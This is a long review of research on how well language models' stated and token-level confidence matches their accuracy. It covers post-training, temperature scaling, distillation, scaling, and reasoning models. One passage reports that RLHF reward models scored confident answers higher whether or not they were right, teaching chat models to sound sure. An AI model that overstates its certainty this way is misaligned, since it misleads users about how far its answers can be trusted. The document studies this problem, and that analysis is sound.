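Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of every model in the table, almost sevenfold in Gemma 3 4B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the increase came from the training itself or from the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. They gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models, then added the template. On average, the training alone raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. Adding the template raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1.

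The best-known precedent is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite as evidence that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training harmed its calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) instead compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and finds GPT-4 better calibrated. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The study suggests that calibration may improve with scale. Because it compares two different models rather than one model before and after post-training, it can't separate the effect of size from that of training, and it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's finding.

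The comparison of base and post-trained models also bears on Xiong and colleagues' suggestion that models overstate their confidence because they imitate people. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage on each option in turn, the base models had calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.52. Only a quarter of the options were right, so underconfidence could contribute at most 0.25. Five of the six base models exceeded that, so they must have been overconfident on some options. The post-trained versions, tested in the chat format, had errors of 0.41 to 0.71, higher in every case. Much of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from pretraining, with post-training adding to it.

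Post-training also makes models treat text in the assistant's turn differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be right. Confidence was higher in the assistant's turn, on average by 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it used a phrase. They call this ownership bias. The test went through all four options instead of using answers the models had chosen, so an answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise confidence in it.

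This suggests that any user could try to get better-calibrated confidence by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking about it as if someone else had written it. Calibration improved in almost every test. But three in four of the answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all the answers would have reduced the calibration error in these tests. The gain may be smaller for answers that are usually right.

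### Why rewards favour certainty

Pretraining and reward training favor different probabilities when a model is unsure. Suppose two answers to a question have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them those probabilities. If the model instead gets one point for each right answer, sampling in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the likelier answer scores 0.60. Reward training therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards 100%. This helps the model get more questions right, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

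Rewards based on human preferences can add a second distortion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models used in RLHF gave confident responses higher scores whether or not they were correct. A chat model trained on such scores learns to sound sure, which affects both the confidence it states and its token probabilities.

If training on a reward harms calibration, post-training that keeps the pretraining loss should harm it less. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had only had supervised fine-tuning, which applies the pretraining loss to example conversations. The third had also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

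That evidence comes from a single model lineage, so it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning generally preserves calibration. Zhu et al. (2023), cited by Sanz-Guerrero et al., identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. Their finding is consistent with the theory, because the pretraining loss calibrates a model only to the text it trains on, and conversations written by another model may be far more uniform than people's answers.

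### Repairing the damage with one number

Kadavath and colleagues adjusted their poorly calibrated RLHF models simply by raising the temperature to 2.5. This is the temperature scaling that Tian and colleagues used, with β = 1/2.5 = 0.4. It raises every option's probability to the power β and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% become 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on three evaluations.

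The success of this simple change suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the base model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues present this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 12 newer models. It fits a temperature that brings a post-trained model's option probabilities as close as possible to those of its base model, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On the medical questions in MedMCQA, this reduced ECE from 30.1 to 3.1 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and from 23.1 to 2.8 for Llama 3 8B. The average ECE across the 12 models was about 5 points after the adjustment. Asking Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 8B to state their confidence gave errors of 32.9 and 28.5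 points, which were higher than those of their unadjusted option probabilities.

The temperature of 2.5 is not a universal repair, because Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model and question set. Post-training also changed which answers the models preferred, in addition to sharpening their probabilities. In a typical pair, the base and post-trained models preferred different options on 29% of the MedMCQA questions and 47% of the questions in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Changing the temperature can't alter which option ranks first. If the fit gives these disagreements full weight, it can raise the temperature so far that the model becomes underconfident. An earlier method left such questions out, while SupportCal gives them less weight, depending on how much the base model and several other base models support the post-trained model's choice. This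 reduced the average error on MedMCQA from 6.7 to about 5.1 points.

### Distillation from a teacher that can see the answer

Models can also learn certainty by imitation. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, a form of post-training in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student generates a response from the question alone. The teacher has the same weights, but its prompt also contains extra material, such as a worked solution. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's at every point in the response.

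When the response ends with a stated confidence, the teacher puts almost all its probability on a number near 100% because it has the solution in its prompt. The student learns to write that number too, although its own chance of success may be 30% and it won't have the solution when people use it. The solution in the prompt also makes the teacher concentrate its probability on fewer solutions, and the student learns to do the same throughout the response.

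Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B before and after distillation from demonstrations, on science questions and on tasks that require calling software tools.

| Task | Stage | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Before | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 |
| Science | After | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 |
| Tool use | Before | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 |
| Tool use | After | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 |

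Distillation raised confidence, but it raised accuracy more, so the gap between them narrowed on both tasks. The researchers nevertheless conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse. Their measure of discrimination supports them better, at least on tool use. It is the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, and unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties. On tool use, it fell from 0.40 to 0.09 because nearly all answers now had the same confidence. On science, it rose from 0.31 to 0.39.

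After distillation, Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters all stated an average confidence close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", which overstates it, because when confidence stays near 100%, any gain in accuracy narrows the gap between the two. But stated confidence that doesn't change with a model's ability isn't an estimate of that ability. All these models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the result concerns post-training, not the effect of larger pretraining runs.

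The proposed fix still trains the student on the teacher's reasoning but replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts. With this change, Qwen3 8B's average confidence on tool use fell to 69.9%, within a percentage point of its accuracy. Its ECE was still 0.228, because it was overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. Discrimination recovered to 0.56, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary distillation.

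### Calibration over longer texts

Even for base models, the good results concern short answers. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, examined passages of up to 1,024 tokens, where no answer is right or wrong. They compared the model's average entropy per token, which is how uncertain it is about each next token as it generates text, with its average log loss per token on human-written text, which is how badly it predicts that text. In a calibrated model the two are equal.

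Base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text went on. A model that happens to write something unusual must continue from it, and the oddities build up. The researchers tested four families with 410 million to 72 billion parameters and fitted the relation

calibration error ∝ (model size)^s

The exponent s was about −0.05 for Wikipedia passages and stories, and about −0.3 for computer code. With these exponents, a model 100 times larger has about 20% less error on ordinary text, but 75% less on code.

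Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how often rare items occur. In their simple model, generation goes wrong when the model produces a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For ordinary text, α is near 1, so the exponent is near zero and the chance barely falls, because more data keeps introducing new rare tokens. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33. Three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, and newer model families improved somewhat faster with size than older ones.

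Instruction tuning reduced the entropy, but it also made the models worse at predicting human text, and the largest ones ended up with too little entropy. Lowering the sampling temperature also made their predictions worse. Cao and colleagues proved that the entropy can be corrected without making predictions worse, if one can predict how uncertain the model will be about the rest of the text after each possible next token. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so nobody could run it in practice.

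## Better judgment or only more right answers: separating calibration from accuracy

Many claims that larger models give better confidence estimates are based on calibration error, which can fall even when a model gets no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer. The table shows its scores as it gets more answers right.

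| Answers that are right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Between the first row and the second, the expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.40 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.13. The model's judgment hasn't improved, since it still gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. For a constant confidence q and a share a of right answers,

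ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.01 until accuracy reaches q, and raises it by 0.01 after that. This is why the model looks worse calibrated at 98% accuracy than at 85%. The Brier score falls steadily as accuracy rises, as long as q is above one half.

Real models vary their confidence, but much the same thing can happen to them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider two models that differ only in how often they are right. Both have an average confidence of μ₁ in their right answers and μ₀ in their wrong ones, with the same spread around each average. If both are overconfident in every bin, the more accurate model's ECE is lower by

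(difference in accuracy) × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With averages of 92% and 88%, the second factor is 0.96, so a model with accuracy ten percentage points higher has an ECE 0.096 lower. The two models still have the same AUROC.

### Stated confidence across model sizes

Shen (2026) found this pattern in practice in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. The study tested 11 post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, all multiple-choice, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

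| Model | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
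| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

For every model on both question sets, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00. ECE fell with size because, in Shen's words, "accuracy climbs toward a fixed confidence level". Gemma's results on ARC are close to the constant-confidence example. Accuracy rose by 64 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.62, while AUROC stayed at about 0.51.

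Accuracy doesn't explain everything in the table, though. Qwen's AUROC on ARC rose from 0.522 to 0.655, too large a rise to attribute to chance, given that the larger model's figure has a standard error of about 0.03. AUROC also rose clearly on TruthfulQA for Qwen and Gemma, but hardly changed for Llama. Some larger models did judge their answers better, but ECE didn't reliably show which ones. On ARC, ECE fell more for Gemma than for Qwen, even though Qwen's judgment improved and Gemma's didn't.

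The calibration advantage of the larger models was also easy to remove. Shen used 200 labelled questions from each set to fit Platt scaling, an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability. On ARC, this reduced the ECE to 0.030 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.031 for the 4-billion model and 0.051 for the 12-billion model. AUROC stayed the same. Temperature scaling was much less effective for the weakest models because it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. A model that is right a quarter of the time and always more than 50% confident will still have an ECE of at least 0.25 after temperature scaling. The smallest Gemma model had an ECE of 0.262 on ARC.

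The order of the answer options could also have produced false gains in calibration. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option and gave 95% confidence each time would have had perfect accuracy and an ECE of just 0.05. Shuffling the options reduced that strategy's accuracy to 24.8%.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

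Yang and colleagues developed a way to compare the calibration of two models that differ in accuracy. They applied it to a small and a large post-trained model from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They used five question sets, including TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro.

After each answer, the researchers asked the model for a stated confidence or measured P(True), with no worked examples in either prompt. As a third signal, they measured agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the first.

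The researchers then compared each pair of models in three ways, in addition to the usual comparison of raw scores:

- **Shared outcomes.** Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so that their accuracy is the same. At least 55% of the questions remained in every comparison.
- **Reweighting.** Keep every answer, but give the more accurate model's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
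- **Shared answers.** Pool the answers of both models and measure each model's confidence in all of them.

On TriviaQA, for example, the larger Qwen model was right 71.7% of the time and the smaller one 41.4%. Reweighting therefore counts each of the larger model's right answers as 0.58 of an answer (41.4 / 71.7) and each wrong one as 2.07 answers (58.6 / 28.3). The next table gives the ECE on TriviaQA for Qwen and Llama.

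| Models and signal | Smaller model | Larger model | Larger model, reweighted | Smaller model, shared answers | Larger model, shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, stated confidence | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.400 | 0.284 | 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5, P(True) | 0.259 | 0.174 | 0.325 | 0.257 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5, agreement | 0.089 | 0.117 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1, stated confidence | 0.299 | 0.189 | 0.295 | 0.236 | 0.188 |
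| Llama 3.1, P(True) | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.298 | 0.191 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3.1, agreement | 0.194 | 0.170 | 0.118 | 0.216 | 0.300 |

In the raw scores, the larger model was better calibrated in five of the six rows. Reweighting reversed the ranking for both of Qwen's ratings and for Llama's P(True), and left Llama's two models almost equally calibrated on stated confidence. On agreement, the smaller Qwen model was better calibrated before and after reweighting, while reweighting widened the larger Llama model's lead. On the questions with shared outcomes, stated confidence was almost equally well calibrated for both sizes in each family (0.270 and 0.276 for Qwen, 0.183 for both Llama models).

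On MMLU-Pro, the larger Qwen model's ECE for stated confidence was 0.218 lower than the smaller model's before reweighting, but only 0.012 lower after.

The published GPT-OSS scores can't show whether the larger model keeps its lead when the two sizes are compared at equal accuracy. Each model's adjusted scores in the size comparison are identical to those in a separate comparison of its high and low reasoning settings, so they don't put the two sizes at equal accuracy.

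At least one of the three methods reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 combinations of models, questions and signals, which also include comparisons between reasoning settings. That number overstates the problem, because any of the three methods could reverse a ranking and some models were nearly tied. Under a stricter test, which required both the raw difference and the opposite adjusted difference to be too large to attribute to chance, 31 rankings reversed. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points.

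The three signals were sensitive to different adjustments. For stated confidence, the most common pattern was a reversal under both shared outcomes and reweighting but not under shared answers (35% of cases). For agreement, the most common pattern was a reversal under shared answers alone (also 35%). P(True) had no dominant pattern; 22.5% of cases reversed only under reweighting and 20% only under shared answers.

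### What a reversal means

Reweighting can make an accurate model look poorly calibrated. Suppose a large model always says 80% and is right 80% of the time, while a small one always says 65% and is right half the time. The large model has an ECE of zero and the small one has 0.15. Reweighting the large model's answers to 50% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.30, so it now ranks below the small one, even though its confidence matched its actual accuracy. A model that was actually right less often should also be less confident, but reweighting lowers only the accuracy.

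A reversal therefore shows that the larger model's lead depended on its accuracy, but not that the larger model is worse at judging its answers. Reweighting can't test discrimination, because it gives all right answers one weight and all wrong answers another, which leaves AUROC unchanged. Yang and colleagues report only ECE and Brier scores, so their study doesn't establish whether the larger models were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

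The comparison on shared answers is a better test of judgment because both models rate the same answers, so the share that are correct is the same for both. On TriviaQA, the larger model in both families had the lower ECE, whether it stated a number or chose "True" or "False". Kadavath et al. (2022) likewise found that larger models were better at judging the same samples. Agreement favoured the smaller models here, but it suits this test poorly because it reflects what a model tends to write rather than how it rates a given answer.

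### When confidence rises with size

Stated confidence hardly changed with size in the small models, but other measures of confidence can rise faster than accuracy. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. They measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers, grouped by meaning. The table combines results from three question sets.

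| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3 2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3 38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

Larger models were usually more accurate, except for the largest InternVL3 model, but they weren't reliably better calibrated. In LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy rose by about 4 points and confidence by 11, so the larger model was more overconfident. A larger model's samples can agree more closely without being right much more often.

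Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between neighbouring model sizes, treating yes-or-no questions, open questions and the two combined as separate cases. They used a version of calibration error with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The error fell in eight comparisons and rose in seven, with an average increase of 0.012. The comparisons overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent tests. Still, they show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee lower calibration error. Kapoor and colleagues' zero-shot results, in which ECE didn't improve as models became more accurate, could have the same explanation.

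Kapikiran and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4.1 with models as small as 3 billion parameters is more useful for assessing discrimination, because it reports AUROC. They tried nine ways of scoring confidence and plotted the best for each model on each question set. The most accurate model never had the highest AUROC. On the medical questions in MedMCQA, GPT-4.1 reached 45% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.67, while Ministral 3 3B reached about 21% and 0.74. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC of the two, 0.71 to 0.62.

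The choice of scoring method often affected AUROC more than the choice of model did. On MMLU, the AUROC of Ministral 3 3B ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 depending on the method, while the five models' best results ranged from 0.62 to 0.72. Picking the best of nine methods after seeing the results also inflates every model's score.

Equal AUROCs don't necessarily mean that two models judge equally well, since each model rated its own answers, and a strong model's remaining errors are harder to spot. If GPT-4.1 and a small model rated the same answers, GPT-4.1 might do better. But a user needs a model's confidence to separate its own right answers from its wrong ones, and these results show no advantage for larger models in doing that.

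### Harder and easier questions

The same model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using prompts with one worked example. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On the easier science and reading questions, all but one of the models were underconfident.

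Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, which Michael and colleagues attribute to its size. The questions may simply not have been easy for such a small model.

Tests differ in more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, which varies difficulty alone. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks it to predict the age at death. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual chance from US life tables. With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the actual chance was 92.0%.

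Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Confidence that changes too little will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

To measure the effect, they calculated the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a slope near 1 means it hardly adjusts. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so it behaved much like the constant-confidence model. The slope was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for Llama 3.1 70B.

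LifeEval also comes close to holding accuracy constant, because nobody can predict a lifespan precisely. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, yet their ECE ranged from 0.025 to 0.267, so accuracy can't account for those differences. The remaining model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48.4% and had an ECE of 0.142. The 70-billion-parameter version was more accurate, at 53.5%, but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.185, because its average confidence was 12 points higher.

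The hard-easy effect complicates any scaling trend measured on a fixed test, because the test gets easier as models get larger. If confidence rises more slowly than accuracy, larger models will look less overconfident, until they become underconfident and calibration error starts to rise. On a harder test, the same models could still be overconfident.

Confidence thresholds are hard to transfer from one dataset to another. Shen used ARC to choose thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 20% among the questions a model answered, then applied them to TruthfulQA. The new questions were harder, but the models' confidence rarely fell below the thresholds. Qwen2.5 7B answered 99.8% of the questions and got 30.8% of those wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.9% and got about half of them wrong.

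### Which of Kadavath et al.'s trends need better judgment

Accuracy alone could explain some of the improvements with size that Kadavath and colleagues reported, but not others.

Larger models had lower ECE on lettered questions, but this may partly reflect higher accuracy rather than better judgment of their own uncertainty. The ECE counted only the option with the highest probability, so an overconfident model would have improved just by choosing the right option more often. Accuracy and calibration error were not correlated across BIG-Bench tasks, which is some evidence against this explanation. The calibration curves are better evidence that the probabilities were informative, because the largest models were well calibrated at low probabilities as well as high ones. A model with constant confidence would produce a single point instead of a curve. But the paper doesn't show how much of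 the improvement came from accuracy.

The True/False test on options written by people gives stronger evidence of better judgment. For every model, half the proposed answers were true, so a larger model could gain an advantage only by judging them better, not by producing more right answers.

When models judged their own answers, the improvement in calibration with the six fixed examples is the weakest evidence of better judgment. P(True) was typically close to 50% with those examples, and if it were always exactly 50%, the ECE would be |a − 0.5|. A small model that was right 5% of the time would then have an ECE of 0.45, and a larger one that was right 45% of the time would have an ECE of 0.05, even if neither could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both would have a Brier score of 0.25, since the formula above doesn't depend on accuracy when q is 0.5. In general, though, accuracy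 affects both Brier scores and the margin between accepted answers and all answers, so neither measure can isolate judgment.

This effect can't explain the rise in AUROC on the models' own samples, since giving every sample the same confidence yields an AUROC of 0.5 at any level of accuracy. Comparisons in which models of different sizes judged the same samples support the same conclusion.

AUROC depends partly on how well a model can answer the questions. If a small model gets only a few answers right, some of them may be lucky guesses, which no judge could tell from the wrong answers. As models improve, more of their right answers come from knowledge and are easier to recognise. Part of the rise in AUROC may reflect this change in the answers, but the model still has to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

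When Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on new tasks, its AUROC and calibration both improved with model size. The rise in AUROC is evidence that larger models better predict which questions they can answer, but the better calibration could partly reflect higher accuracy.

### What users gain from larger models

A user benefits from lower calibration error whatever its cause. Someone who acts on every answer that a model rates at 90% will be wrong half the time with the first model in the opening table, but 15% of the time with the second. The second model's stated confidence is safer to rely on, even though it is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

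Shen looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence, based on 200 labelled questions. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold, and all three involved the two largest Qwen models. On ARC, Qwen2.5 14B could answer 99.8% of the questions with an error rate of 8.1%. Confidence contributed almost nothing to this result, because the model was accurate enough to answer nearly every question and stay below the 20% limit.

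On TruthfulQA, the same model got 21.5% of all questions wrong, so it could meet the limit only by declining some of them. It answered the 43.6% it was most confident about and got 14.2% of those wrong. This gain did depend on discrimination, and it left more than half the questions to a person. With the limit at 10%, none of the 11 models had an acceptable threshold on either set of questions.

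## Models that reason before they answer

Most of the models discussed so far answered at once or after brief reasoning. Reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, in which they may try several approaches, check results and start again. Developers train them to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, to get more answers right. Long reasoning could also affect how well a model states its confidence. The explanations in Tian et al. barely changed calibration, but they were one sentence long, too short to include a failed attempt.

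Long reasoning could improve calibration because the model's stated confidence can draw on the working that precedes it. If the model solves a problem in two ways and gets different results, that is evidence that its answer may be wrong. One long response can therefore contain some of the information that otherwise comes from comparing separate samples.

Reasoning before answering could also make calibration worse, because a model's checks often repeat the mistake they are meant to catch. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and a check confirms 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each independent confirmation multiplies the odds by 4.5, so the chance rises to 82% after one, 95% after two and 99% after three. But if each check relies on the same false assumption as the answer, it confirms wrong answers as often as right ones, and the chance stays at 50%. A model that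 treats such checks as independent becomes more overconfident the longer it reasons.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the strongest positive case in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. One of the six, Qwen3, can run with its long reasoning on or off. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (factual questions with a single clear answer), and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects.

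The researchers used a prompt with no worked examples. They told every model to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and finally to choose one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Three of the reasoning models rarely reflected on their confidence, so the researchers forced them to. Giving the ordinary models a similar second step did not close the gap between them and the reasoning models.

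The table shows three of the pairs on the trivia questions and on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Accuracy, SuperGPQA | ECE, SuperGPQA | AUROC, SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 33.3% | 0.431 | 0.522 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 40.1% | 0.245 | 0.537 |
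| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 40.2% | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 40.2% | 0.327 | 0.572 |
| EXAONE 3.5 Instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 23.8% | 0.494 | 0.567 |
| EXAONE Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 30.9% | 0.396 | 0.542 |

Higher accuracy can't explain these results. The two GLM models answered the same share of SuperGPQA questions correctly, so the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.460 to 0.327 came entirely from their stated confidence. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

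On hard questions, though, the reasoning models improved mostly by being less confident in general. Their AUROC on SuperGPQA was between 0.54 and 0.57, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full tables give 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than its counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, also have identical scores to three decimals on all six question sets, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Without one model's duplicate scores, the count is 26 of 30.

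### Removing parts of the reasoning

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of thought that R1-Distill-Qwen had written and prompted it again for an answer and a confidence. They used GPT-4.1 to remove either the hedging phrases, such as "I think" and "maybe", or everything that did not lead directly to the final answer, such as rejected alternatives and backtracking. They also tried removing the final reflection on confidence, or all of the reasoning.

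| Reasoning the model could read | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reflection on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

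Of the three edits, removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most, even though accuracy hardly changed. On TriviaQA, it made the ECE slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. This supports both arguments above, that a record of failed attempts keeps confidence down and that a one-sided record raises it.

Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the use of only two values. But merging values doesn't raise AUROC when the finer distinctions between them are accurate, because a tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half. The phrases had probably lowered confidence by roughly the right amount on average, but added noise about which answers deserved lower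 confidence.

Two further experiments suggest that the reasoning itself improves confidence estimates. In the first, the researchers cut off the chains of thought at eleven points from start to end and collected an answer and a confidence at each. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as more of the chain was kept, while ordinary models showed no consistent trend. In the second, ordinary models saw three examples of long reasoning in the prompt, and their confidence estimates improved too. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. This is a few-shot result, although the examples came from another model's reasoning and were not chosen to show how often GLM-4 was right.

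Adding the word "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue past its natural stopping point did not reliably help. The advantage of reasoning models over ordinary models increased with model size, but Yoon and colleagues report this only for the Brier score on one question set.

### More reasoning in the same model

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable verdict. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five question sets, using four zero-shot prompts that asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Calibration was good on the easier sets but poor on SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across the five sets, Gemini's ECE had a perfect negative correlation with its accuracy, so it was worst calibrated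 where it got the fewest questions right. An overconfident model that always stated the same confidence would show the same pattern. Claude's ECE depended least on its accuracy.

The researchers then varied how long Claude and o3-mini could reason. They write in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but their detailed results are more mixed. Averaged over all the questions, longer reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If stated confidence hadn't changed, an overconfident model's ECE would have fallen by the full 10.8 points, so confidence must have risen by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, ECE rose much more than accuracy, which rose only a little because reasoning can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned.

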